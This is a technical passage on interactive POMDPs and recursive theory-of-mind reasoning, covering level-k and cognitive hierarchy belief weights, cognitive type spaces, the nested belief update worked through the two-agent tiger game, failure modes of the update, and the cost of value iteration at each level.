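Under both $b_j'$ and $b_j''$, $j$ thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. So $i$ doesn't know where the tiger is, is sure that $j$ doesn't know either, and is unsure whether $j$ thinks that $i$ knows. Whether $j$ thinks so can affect how it plays. If $j$ thinks that $i$ knows where the tiger is, it expects $i$ to open a door soon. That would reset the tiger's location, so $j$ has reason to rely less on growls it heard earlier.

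This belief is easy to write down only because it includes just two of $j$'s possible level-1 beliefs. A complete level-2 belief would have to cover every pair of curves, and curves can have any shape. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz argue that a program for such a belief must fail to return a probability for some of the lower-level beliefs. Their proof infers that the description of a curve may not be finite because there is no limit on how many parameters a curve might need. That doesn't follow, since whole numbers have no maximum length either, and programs can handle them. Their practical advice to use representations with a limited number of parameters is still sound, because a program has to store the belief somehow. Their own experiments use hand-picked examples like the one above. *NestRL* instead trains a neural network to compress the beliefs into vectors.

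### Dividing belief among the lower levels

The construction determines which models a level-$l$ agent can have beliefs about, but not how much probability each level should get. Economists have mostly used two rules for this. In a level-k model, a level-$k$ player is certain that everyone else is at level $k-1$. In a cognitive hierarchy model, the player divides its probability among all the levels below its own.

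The standard cognitive hierarchy comes from Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. They assume that each further step of reasoning strains working memory more, so that the number of level-$k$ players relative to level-$(k-1)$ players falls in proportion to $1/k$. This gives a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is its mean $\tau$. A level-$k$ player knows the true proportions of the levels below its own but ignores everyone else, so it rescales those proportions to add up to one:

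$$f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}, \qquad g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} f(m)} \quad \text{for } h < k$$

Here $f(h)$ is the share of level-$h$ players in the population, and $g_k(h)$ is the share that a level-$k$ player believes in.

Camerer and colleagues suggest a mean of 1.5 as a reasonable default. With that mean, 22.3% of players are at level 0 and 33.5% are at level 1. A level-2 player assumes that all other players belong to these two groups, so it rescales the shares to 0.4 and 0.6. In the two-thirds guessing game, level-0 players average 50 and level-1 players guess 33.3. The level-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. Under the predecessor rule, it would expect an average of 33.3 and guess 22.2.

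The gap grows at higher levels:

| Level | Guess under the predecessor rule | Guess under Poisson weights with mean 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

As the level rises, guesses approach the equilibrium of zero under the predecessor rule but settle near 22.3 under Poisson weights. With Poisson weights, a deep reasoner knows that most people are not deep reasoners. A level-10 player under the predecessor rule is certain that everybody else is at level 9, but only about one person in 42,000 in this population is. Camerer and colleagues call the predecessor rule's beliefs "increasingly irrational" because they get further from the true distribution as the level rises.

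At level 2, however, the predecessor rule can give the better guess. If everyone uses Poisson weights, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. The level-2 Poisson player guesses 26.7, which is too high because the player ignores everyone at level 2 or above, who make up 44% of the population. A level-2 player using the predecessor rule would guess 22.2 and nearly win. This player also ignores those people, but offsets the error by ignoring the level-0 players too.

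Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the predecessor rule fits experimental data about as well as theirs, but object that it makes implausible predictions in some games. In one, many players decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and entering is profitable only if there is room for everyone who enters. Suppose there is room for 70% of the players. If half the level-0 players enter, a level-1 player expects spare room and enters. A level-2 player under the predecessor rule expects everyone to enter, so it stays out. A level-3 player expects nobody to enter, so it enters, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. These choices would be the same with room for 55% or 95%, whereas in experiments entry rises smoothly with the size of the market.

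With Poisson weights, a level-2 player expects half of the level-0 players and all of the level-1 players to enter, which is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 80% of the players. The level-2 player therefore stays out when there is room for 70% and enters when there is room for 95%. Mixing the levels makes its choice depend on the size of the market. The simulated drivers of Li and colleagues are cautious at level 1 and aggressive at level 2, and they alternate for the same reason as the players in the market game.

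The two rules are the ends of a continuous range. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each level's share by a factor $p$ for every step that separates it from the player:

$$g_k(h; p) \propto p^{\,k-h} f(h)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the cognitive hierarchy, and as $p$ approaches zero it becomes the predecessor rule. With $p = 0.5$ and a Poisson mean of 1.5, a level-2 player assigns probability 0.25 to level 0 and 0.75 to level 1, expects an average guess of 37.5, and guesses 25.

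Researchers have extended both rules to agents that act repeatedly. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) builds a version of each into a learning algorithm. The predecessor version is a limiting case of the Poisson one, because a large Poisson mean puts nearly all the weight on the level just below. The paper calls it a special case, but a large mean also implies a population of deep reasoners, while the predecessor rule implies nothing about the population. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) uses Poisson levels in stochastic games, where the agents' joint actions change the state from turn to turn, and models each agent's level independently.

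Neither rule lets a player believe in others at its own level. Camerer and colleagues justify this partly by people's overconfidence about their relative skill and partly on computational grounds. If level-2 players believed in other level-2 players, the modeller would have to find a choice that was a best response to a mixture including itself, which would bring back, inside each level, the circularity that the levels were meant to remove. Camerer and colleagues also tested a version with same-level beliefs on five data sets, and it fitted worse.

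An I-POMDP designer doesn't have to follow either rule. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition lets a level-$l$ agent start with any distribution over the lower-level models. They leave this prior open, but they mention in a footnote that they were considering basing it on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The extra freedom seems to add little when describing a human population. When Camerer and colleagues estimated the share of each level up to 7 separately, the log likelihood improved by less than 1% in four of five data sets.

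The freedom to choose how much weight each lower level gets matters more for an agent that watches its opponent over many turns. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so an agent that starts out certain its opponent is at level 2 will never learn that the opponent is really at level 0. This is a good reason to give every lower level some weight, even if a different distribution fits one-shot experiments better.

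A free prior also requires more detailed beliefs from level 3 upwards. As *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) explains, a level-1 player can only believe that others are at level 0, while a level-2 player has to divide its belief between levels 0 and 1. A level-3 player also needs a belief about how level-2 players divide theirs. In the guessing game, a level-2 player who puts probability $q$ on level 0 guesses $\tfrac{2}{3}\,(50q + 33.3(1-q))$, which ranges from 22.2 to 33.3, so a level-3 player can't predict the guess without a belief about $q$. The predecessor and Poisson rules avoid this problem because each gives all level-2 players the same $q$, which is 0 under the predecessor rule and 0.4 under Poisson weights with mean 1.5.

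### Separating depth from beliefs about depth

A level number in these models does two jobs. It limits how many steps a player can reason through, and it determines what the player believes about everyone else. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, separates the two. In his framework, a player's *cognitive type* consists of a bound on the player's own reasoning and a belief about the cognitive types of the others. A *cognitive type space* is a collection

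$$(C_i,\; k_i,\; \nu_i)_{i=1,\dots,I}$$

for $I$ players. $C_i$ is the set of cognitive types that player $i$ might have, $k_i(c_i)$ is the bound of type $c_i$, and $\nu_i(c_i)$ is that type's probability distribution over the types of the other players. The one restriction is that every type with a bound above zero is certain that the others have lower bounds than its own:

$$\nu_i(c_i)\big(\{c_{-i} : k_{-i}(c_{-i}) < k_i(c_i)\}\big) = 1 \quad \text{whenever } k_i(c_i) > 0$$

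The subscript $-i$ stands for all the players except $i$. Strzalecki says modellers impose this restriction because it avoids circularity and because a player can't work through more steps for somebody else than for itself.

Both standard models are special cases in which the bound determines the belief, so that there is only one type per level and the types can simply be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the level-k model, $\nu_i(k)$ puts all its weight on $k-1$. In the cognitive hierarchy, $\nu_i(k)$ is a fixed distribution $\lambda$ over levels, cut off below $k$ and rescaled:

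$$\nu_i(k)(n) = \frac{\lambda(n)}{\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\lambda(m)} \quad \text{for } n < k$$

Choosing a Poisson distribution for $\lambda$ gives Camerer and colleagues' version. The framework also allows a weighted average of the two beliefs, or a space with several types at the same level. Strzalecki constructs a universal space that contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about bounds.

Suppose the guessing game has two kinds of level-2 player. One uses Poisson weights and guesses 26.7, while the other uses the predecessor rule and guesses 22.2. A level-3 player who thinks everyone else is at level 2, split equally between the two kinds, expects an average of 24.4 and guesses 16.3. Neither standard model can describe this player, because each has only one kind of level-2 player. The modeller still works from the bottom up, taking level-0 play as given and finding the best response of each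 type with bound 1, then bound 2, and so on.

Separating the two parts also shows that a player's bound alone does not determine how it acts. A player with a bound of 3 who is sure that everyone else is at level 0 guesses 33.3, just like a level-1 player, and would make the same guess with a bound of 30 unless its beliefs changed too. Strzalecki relies on this in analysing a coordination problem called the email game, where the outcome depends on what players believe about each other's bounds. In an I-POMDP under the 2005 definition, strategy level $l$ is likewise the deepest nesting that the agent can represent, and a level-5 agent that is certain it faces a level-0 opponent will act like a level-1 agent.

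A cognitive type contains less than an I-POMDP type. It has no belief about the tiger, for instance, because Strzalecki builds beliefs about the physical world into the payoffs and treats players who disagree about the world as different players. An I-POMDP type has one joint distribution over the world and the other agent, which it needs in order to learn about both from the same evidence.

### Limiting the number of models at each level

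None of these definitions limits how many models an agent considers at each level. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, limit both depth and breadth. Their theory is about how people work out what someone else believes from what that person has seen and been told, and it leaves the choice of action to other processes. Each person has a whole-number *sophistication*, written $S_1$ for the person doing the reasoning and $S_i$ for what that person attributes to target $i$. (This $S$ is not the set of physical states.) The reasoning about target $i$ stops at depth

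$$S_i^{\text{eff}} = \min(S_1, S_i)$$

and at each depth $k$ beyond the first, every model branches into at most $S_1\rho^k$ further models, rounded down, where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1.

With $S_1 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.8$, this allows two branches at depth 2, two at depth 3 and one at depth 4. If the target also has a sophistication of 4, the tree contains the target plus 2, 4 and 4 models at these depths, or 11 in all. With four branches at every depth, it would contain 85. If the reasoner thinks the target has a sophistication of only 2, the tree contains only three models.

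Gurney and Marsella, like Strzalecki, distinguish a reasoner's own limit from the limits it attributes to others. But they let a reasoner believe that someone else is more sophisticated than itself, which Strzalecki's restriction rules out. The reasoner still can't follow the extra steps, so it models the other person only as deeply as its own limit allows.

Gurney and Marsella assume that the tree narrows, and they don't estimate $\rho$ from data. Their formula gives only the number of models to keep, so an I-POMDP designer using it would still have to choose which ones.

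## Updating a belief about another agent's beliefs

Each time agent $i$ acts and hears something, it has to revise its joint belief about the tiger and about $j$. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent predicts how the world may have changed and then checks each possible state against what it observed. An I-POMDP agent also has to predict what $j$ did from its models of $j$, because $j$'s action affects the world and $i$ doesn't see it. It also has to update the beliefs in those models, because $j$ has made an observation of its own.

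### The update equation

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the update from Bayes' rule. Unprimed symbols describe the situation before the turn, and primed symbols describe it afterwards. Agent $i$ has taken action $a_i$ and observed $o_i$, and $a = (a_i, a_j)$ is the joint action.

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s,a,s')\, O_i(s',a,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

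The first sum covers every interactive state that $i$ thought possible, as long as $j$'s frame in it matches the frame in $\theta_j'$. As before, $\beta$ makes the results add up to one. The other factors are:

- $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$, the probability that $j$ took action $a_j$. Agent $i$ finds it by solving $j$'s decision problem. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally, and every other action gets zero.
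- $T_i(s,a,s')$, the probability that the two actions together turned state $s$ into $s'$.
- $O_i(s',a,o_i)$, the probability that $i$ would observe what it did observe. In the tiger game this depends on $j$'s action, because doors creak.
- $O_j(s',a,o_j)$, the probability of each observation that $j$ might have made. Agent $i$ doesn't know which one $j$ made, so it adds up over all of them.
- $\tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$, which is 1 if a $j$ that believed $b_j$, did $a_j$ and observed $o_j$ would now believe $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise.

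Agent $i$'s action appears in $O_j$ but not in $\tau$. If $i$ opens the left door, it knows that $j$ will probably hear a creak from the left. But $j$ doesn't know what $i$ did, so what $j$ concludes from the creak depends on $j$'s model of $i$.

The function $O_j$ also determines both what $j$ is likely to hear and how $j$ interprets it. The equation therefore can't represent a $j$ that overestimates its own hearing unless the designer uses a separate function for each.

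A subintentional model has no belief to update, so $i$ takes the probability of $a_j$ directly from the model and adds $o_j$ to $j$'s observation history.

The calculation is easier to follow in two steps. In the *prediction* step, $i$ works out where things could stand after the turn, separately for each action that $j$ might have taken:

$$\hat b_{a_j}(s',\theta_j') = \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j)\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\,T_i(s,a,s') \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

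In the *correction* step, $i$ weights each prediction by how well it explains the observation, and adds them up:

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{a_j} O_i(s',a,o_i)\,\hat b_{a_j}(s',\theta_j')$$

The predictions have to stay separate until the correction because the same observation can be stronger evidence for some actions than for others. A creak from the left is good evidence for a prediction in which $j$ opened the left door but poor evidence for one in which $j$ listened.

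### Why the calls end at level 0

To find $\tau$, agent $i$ has to run $j$'s belief update. If $i$ is at level 2 and $j$ at level 1, that update contains its own $\tau$, which requires running the level-0 update that $j$ attributes to $i$. The factor $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ also depends on lower-level models, since solving $j$'s decision problem involves $j$'s predictions about $i$. Suppose $i$ considers two possible beliefs for $j$, each of which includes two possible beliefs for $i$. If every candidate belief has a single best action and six possible observations, one level-2 update requires 12 level-1 updates and 144 level-0 updates.

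The recursive calls stop at level 0 because a level-0 belief is only about the physical state, so there is no other agent's belief to update. The level-0 update uses the POMDP formula and averages over the other agent's actions with fixed probabilities.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz write out this bottom step in full. They average over the other agent's actions separately in the transition function and the observation function. This loses the link between a creak and an opened door, so a level-0 $j$ that hears a creak learns nothing from it about whether the tiger has moved. A level-1 agent does learn from creaks, because it multiplies the transition and observation probabilities for each action of $j$ and then adds the products.

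### The tiger game by hand

Suppose $i$ is at level 1, has no idea where the tiger is, and knows that $j$, a level-0 type, has no idea either. Then $i$'s belief has two points, (left, 0.5) and (right, 0.5), each with probability 0.5. Agent $i$ listens. To predict what $j$ does, $i$ solves $j$'s decision problem at a belief of 0.5 and finds that $j$ will certainly listen too, so the tiger stays where it is.

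Next, $i$ works out what $j$ could have heard. A growl from the left would take $j$'s belief to 0.85, and a growl from the right would take it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ hears it on the left with probability 0.85, so the point (left, 0.85) gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

Agent $i$ then hears a growl from the left and no creak. With both agents listening, this has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying gives four products that add up to 0.45, and dividing by 0.45 gives the new belief:

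| Tiger | $j$ heard | $j$'s new belief in "left" | Weight after prediction | Probability of what $i$ heard | Weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Growl left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Growl right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Growl left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Growl right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, so $i$ is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, just as it would be if it were alone. The first and third rows add up to 0.745, which is the probability that $j$ also heard the growl on the left. The silence makes no difference here, because $i$ was already certain that $j$ would listen.

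In the second step that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi trace, $i$ listens again and hears the same thing. Neither 0.85 nor 0.15 is extreme enough for $j$ to open a door, so $i$ still expects it to listen. Each of $j$'s two possible beliefs now splits in two. Because $j$ is a level-0 planner that allows for noise, its belief of 0.85 becomes 0.953 after a growl from the left or 0.385 after a growl from the right. Working through the same steps as before gives eight weights:

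| What $j$ heard | $j$'s belief in "left" | Weight, tiger on the left | Weight, tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.953 | 0.7007 | 0.0007 |
| Left, right | 0.385 | 0.1236 | 0.0039 |
| Right, left | 0.615 | 0.1236 | 0.0039 |
| Right, right | 0.047 | 0.0218 | 0.0218 |

Agent $i$ is now 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. If $j$ has heard the same two growls, it is only 95.3% sure, because it has to allow for the possibility that $i$ opened a door, while $i$ knows that neither of them did. If the next turn is the last, $j$ will open a door when it is more than 90% sure. Agent $i$ therefore expects $j$ to open the right-hand door with probability 0.70, listen with probability 0.26 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.04.

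### Starting with no idea what the other agent believes

If $i$ doesn't know what $j$ believes, it can start with a uniform distribution over $j$'s possible beliefs, whichever side the tiger is on. With two or three turns left, $j$ opens a door only if it is at least 95.5% sure, so $i$ assigns a probability of about 9% to $j$ opening one. If $j$ did open a door, the tiger is now behind a random door and $j$'s belief is 0.5. If $j$ listened, its belief has moved up or down depending on the growl. Beliefs between 0.472 and 0.528 can result from either growl, so $i$'s probability density over $j$'s beliefs has a bump in the middle.

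Suppose $i$ again hears a growl from the left and no creak. Hearing no creak is 18 times as likely if $j$ listened as it is if $j$ opened a door, so the probability that $j$ opened one falls from 9% to about 0.5%. Before the growl, the tiger was equally likely to be on either side whether or not $j$ had moved it, so $i$ is again 85% sure that it is on the left.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's forecast for this case, given earlier, $j$ opens the right door on the next turn with probability 0.025, which looks too low. If $j$ listened and its starting belief was above 0.862, a growl from the left raises that belief above 0.955. About a tenth of the starting beliefs that lead $j$ to listen are above 0.862, and $i$ assigns probability 0.745 to $j$ having heard a growl from the left, so the probability of opening the right door is about 0.076. The same reasoning gives 0.026 for the left door instead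 of 0.009, and 0.90 for listening instead of 0.966.

The error seems to come from describing the curve as flat apart from the bump. A growl from the left maps starting beliefs between 0.862 and 0.955 into the much narrower range from 0.955 to 0.973, so the curve should rise steeply there. The broader point still holds, because the corrected forecast also differs from the level-0 constants and changes with what $i$ hears.

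### Why the agent can forget its history

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that $i$'s nested belief, like the belief in an ordinary POMDP, is a *sufficient statistic* for $i$'s observation history, meaning that once $i$ has the belief, also knowing the history does not improve $i$'s predictions.

The proof follows from the update equation, whose right-hand side contains only the previous belief, the latest action and observation, and functions that don't change. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same further action and observation will take both to the same next belief, and so on for the rest of the game.

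Most of the derivation shows that the right-hand side needs no other terms. It starts from Bayes' rule and sums over the earlier interactive states and $j$'s possible actions. Since both agents act at the same time, $j$'s action depends on its model and not on what $i$ does that turn. Under the two autonomy assumptions, the observation functions don't depend on models and $j$'s frame stays constant. These assumptions simplify the equation, but $i$'s belief can replace its history as long as the interactive state includes everything in the past that affects the future. If the doors $i$ had opened earlier affected $j$'s behavior in a way that $j$'s model didn't include, $i$ would still need its history.

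The result also depends on which models $i$ considers. If $i$'s only model of $j$ is a fixed distribution in which $j$ listens 80% of the time, then hearing ten creaks in a row from the left does not change $i$'s belief about $j$. The same creaks would suggest to an agent with a wider range of models that $j$ prefers the left door.

### Tracking a person's beliefs without planning

An agent can use the update without solving its own decision problem. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) does this with a virtual learner that a person teaches to sort cards into two bins. The learner tracks what it knows about the sorting rule and what the teacher thinks it knows. It has several models of the teacher, with different degrees of bias, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict the cards the teacher places. When it detects a large enough gap between its own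 belief and the one the teacher seems to attribute to it, it tells the teacher which possibilities are still open.

Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler ones that had no model of the teacher. All three learners could give two pieces of feedback at once. After such feedback, people chose more informative cards for the learner with the nested belief than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful, but they weren't more confident in it and didn't finish significantly faster.

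These results show that the feedback helped, but the study didn't directly measure how accurately the learner tracked people's beliefs. In simulations with a known teacher model, the learner eventually assigned a probability of 0.9 or 0.99 to the correct model. Callaghan and colleagues say the method must use less computation before it can handle more complex tasks.

### How the update fails in practice

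That cost comes partly from the number of candidate beliefs, which grows with every observation. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) shows that each step can multiply the number of models by at most the number of $j$'s actions times the number of its observations. In the tiger game, a model with one best action can become six, one for each combination of growl and creak. At that rate, one model would become about 60 million after ten turns.

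The trace above grew more slowly, from one belief to two and then four, because a level-0 $j$ ignores creaks. Without the level-0 noise, it would have held only three beliefs after two turns, since hearing one growl on each side would leave $j$ at 0.5 in either order. The noise gives the more recent growl more weight, so the two orders give 0.385 and 0.615. If $j$ kept listening for ten turns, there would be up to 1,024 beliefs with the noise and 11 without it. The answers stay correct as the list grows, but each update takes longer than the last until the agent runs out of time or memory.

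Zeng and Doshi reduce the list by merging models that lead $j$ to behave identically from then on. On the last turn, for example, $j$ listens at both 0.385 and 0.615, so one of these beliefs can stand for both. They prove that merging leaves $i$'s solution unchanged, because only $j$'s behaviour matters to $i$. However, the agent has to solve at least some of the models to find out which it can merge. Merging also wouldn't suit the card-sorting learner, which needs to know what the teacher believes as well as what the teacher will do. Particle filters also limit the list, by keeping a random sample of fixed size.

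The problem is worse when the correct model of $j$ starts with a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise it. Suppose $i$ is certain that $j$ is a level-0 planner starting from a 50–50 belief, but $j$ opens the left door every turn. Agent $i$ listens twice and each time hears a growl and a creak from the left. Certain that $j$ listened, it dismisses both creaks as false signals, which have a probability of 5% each. It concludes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97 and that opening the right door is worth about +6.7. In fact, $j$ has been resetting the tiger's position by opening the door, so only the second growl is evidence of where it is now. The correct probability is 0.85, and opening the right door is worth −6.5.

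The only sign of the mistake is that $i$ keeps hearing things it considered unlikely. A designer can detect this by recording the probability that $i$ gave to each observation, but not by inspecting $i$'s final belief. If creaks were perfectly reliable, $i$ would have given the first one probability zero, and the update would have failed with a division by zero.

A small prior on the correct model would have prevented the mistake. If $i$ had started with a probability of 1% that $j$ always opens the left door, the same two turns would have raised it to 69%. Agent $i$ would then be 89% sure that the tiger was on the left and, with one move remaining, would listen instead of opening a door. An agent can learn its opponent's strategy level from play in the same way. If the true opponent is missing from the agent's models, how well the agent can still do is a question of bounded optimality.

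Errors at the bottom level also spread to higher levels and can grow as they do. Suppose the real $j$ assumes that the other agent opens each door with probability 0.1, but the designer of $i$ sets this noise to 0.2 in the level-0 model. Both agents have listened twice, $i$ has heard two growls from the left and no creaks, and two turns remain. If the real $j$ has also heard two growls from the left, it is 95.3% sure that the tiger is on the left, but it needs to be 95.5% sure to open a door, so it listens. After the same growls, the modelled $j$ is 93.3% sure and needs only 93.2%, so it opens the right door. Agent $i$ therefore assigns probability 0.745 to $j$ opening a door, but the real $j$ will listen whatever it has heard.

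Agent $i$ then hears no creak. It can't revise the noise setting, so it revises its belief about what $j$ heard. Its probability that $j$ heard one growl from each side rises from 26% to 86% because of the silence alone, although $j$ most likely heard both from the same side. A level-2 agent that models $i$ correctly will predict these mistakes, but one that bases its model of $i$ on the same wrong noise setting will repeat them.

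Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz met the same difficulty when they tried to bound the error from approximate updates. They derived a bound for level-1 agents, whose models of $j$ contain exact level-0 beliefs. At higher levels, $j$'s beliefs are approximate too, and a slight error in one of them can change $j$'s predicted action from the best to the worst. They concluded that it seems difficult to derive a tighter bound at these levels than the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour.

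## Solving the model and what each level costs

To update its belief, agent $i$ has to solve $j$'s decision problem from the bottom up. If $i$ is at level 2 and $j$ at level 1, $i$ first solves the level-0 model of itself inside $j$'s problem. The solution gives the best action for every belief about the tiger, but $j$ needs only the probability of each action. For example, if $j$ thinks there is a 30% chance that $i$ is sure enough to open a door, it plans for a 30% chance that $i$ opens one. Agent $i$ then solves $j$'s problem to get the action probabilities it needs at level 2. In a game of fixed length, $i$ needs these solutions for each number of turns remaining, because $j$ takes more risks on its last turn than with two turns left.

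### The value equation

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the value of a type $\theta_i$, at any level from 1 upwards, as

$$U(\theta_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{is} b_i(is) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, R_i(is,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid a_i, b_i)\, U(\langle b_i', \hat\theta_i \rangle) \Big]$$

Here $is$ denotes an interactive state and $b_i'$ is the belief $i$ will have after observing $o_i$. Unlike the POMDP version, this equation averages the immediate reward over what $j$ might do and takes the next belief from the nested update.

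The lower levels affect $i$'s problem through $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$. Once $i$ has those probabilities, its problem has the same structure as a POMDP. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz caution that standard POMDP software still can't solve it directly. The state includes $j$'s beliefs, so the transition function would have to contain the solutions of $j$'s models.

Value iteration solves the equation by repetition. It starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side to get a better one, and continues. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that with a discount factor below 1 this converges to a single correct value function, as it does for POMDPs. If two guesses differ by at most $d$, one application of the equation leaves them differing by at most $\gamma d$, so the error shrinks by at least that factor each time. The number of iterations that brings the error down to $\epsilon$ is

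$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(R_{\max} / (\epsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

With a maximum reward of 100, an error of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is log 1000 divided by log(1/0.9), or 65.6, which rounds up to 66 iterations. $R_{\max}$ has to cover penalties as well as rewards, so it is 100 in the tiger game, even though the largest reward is 10. The tiger game needs only 44 iterations if the starting guess is zero. An agent that listens forever gets a discounted total of −10, and no agent can get more than 100, so that guess is wrong by at most 100.

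The strategy level doesn't appear in the formula, so a level-5 agent needs no more iterations on its own problem than a level-0 agent does. But it must first solve the models at the levels below. The guarantee covers only one level at a time. If $i$ stops iterating on $j$'s problem while $j$'s values are slightly wrong, it may predict the wrong action wherever two of $j$'s actions are nearly tied in value. Agent $i$'s own values will then converge to those of a best response to the wrong action.

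As in POMDPs, the value function for any finite number of turns is also *piecewise linear and convex*. With one turn left in the tiger game and a probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left, listening is worth −1, opening the right door is worth $110p - 100$ and opening the left door is worth $10 - 110p$. Each is a straight line in $p$, and the value function is the highest of the three lines at each $p$. With more turns left, each line belongs to a *conditional plan*, which specifies what to do now and after each possible observation. A solver can therefore store a finite set of plans instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

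The number of possible plans is finite but grows quickly with the number of turns left. With two turns left, a level-1 agent has three choices now and three after each of the six combinations of growl and creak, which makes $3^7$, or 2,187, plans. With three turns left, there are more than $10^{20}$. Most of these plans are never the best for any belief, so a solver can discard them, but it has to identify them first.

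### What modelling the other agent buys

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare two planners in the two-agent tiger game. The level-1 agent starts with no idea what $j$ believes, while the POMDP planner treats $j$ as noise, using the fixed 0.1/0.8/0.1 probabilities.

With one turn left, the two value functions are identical. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that the level-1 agent's forecast of $j$ matches the noise exactly, but a different forecast would have given the same values, since $j$ can't affect a reward that $i$ collects immediately.

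With two turns left, the level-1 agent's values are higher because it tracks how many turns $j$ has left. It knows that $j$ is more cautious now than it will be on the last turn, so it expects $j$ to open a door with probability 0.09 instead of 0.2. If $i$ is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, the planner with noise expects an undiscounted total of 2.03 points from listening and then acting on what it hears. The level-1 agent expects 2.96, and an agent alone in the room would expect 3.72.

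Those figures are forecasts, and a higher forecast need not mean a higher score. At 85%, both planners listen and then open the right-hand door if they hear a growl from the left, so they would earn the same. With two turns left, their first moves differ only when $i$ is between 95.5% and 96.9% sure of the tiger's position. In that range, the planner with noise opens a door at once, while the level-1 agent listens again. Listening again gains at most about 1.2 points if $j$ behaves as the level-1 agent expects. Most of the gap between the curves at this horizon arises because the planner with noise is too pessimistic about $j$.

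With three turns left, the gap is larger because the level-1 agent can also track how $j$'s belief changes. In the earlier three-turn example, it expects $j$ to listen on the second turn with probability 0.966 (about 0.90 as corrected), while the planner with noise still uses 0.8.

The level-1 agent $i$ can also learn from a creak, which raises its probability that $j$ has just opened a door from about 9% to about 48%. If $j$ did, the tiger has a new random position, and $j$ will know too little to open another door in the next two turns. Two growls from the same side can then be enough for $i$ to open the opposite door, even if it was fairly sure at first that the tiger was behind that door. The planner with noise cannot draw this conclusion from a creak.

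### The cost of a level

Suppose every agent considers $M$ models at each level. A level-1 agent has to solve $M$ level-0 POMDPs before solving its own problem. A level-2 agent has $M$ level-1 models, each with $M$ level-0 models inside it, so it has $M^2$ level-0 POMDPs to solve. Solving a level-$l$ agent's problem therefore requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With 4 models per level and a strategy level of 4, there are $4^4 = 256$ POMDPs at level 0, plus 85 problems at the higher levels, including the agent's own.

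With $K$ other agents and $M$ models of each, the count is on the order of $(KM)^l$, so adding a second opponent to the same example raises the count from 256 to 4,096.

The formula assumes that each model needs its own set of solutions. If all the models at one level contain the same four candidates and differ only in the probabilities they assign to them, the agent can solve each candidate once and reuse the result, which reduces the number of solutions from 341 to 17. Reuse is harder when the models contain beliefs that change every turn and soon diverge.

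Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that solving a finitely nested I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one, as it is for a POMDP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and all known methods for solving one take exponential time in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains that a problem is undecidable if nobody can construct an algorithm that solves it. Undecidability is compatible with the 66 iterations above because value iteration can get within one point of the right value, even though no algorithm can determine the exact value of the best plan in every case.

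These classes don't show how much computing time extra levels add. A computer can solve 256 POMDPs one after another in the same memory, so a class defined by memory hardly reflects the extra work, but the user still waits 256 times as long as for one.

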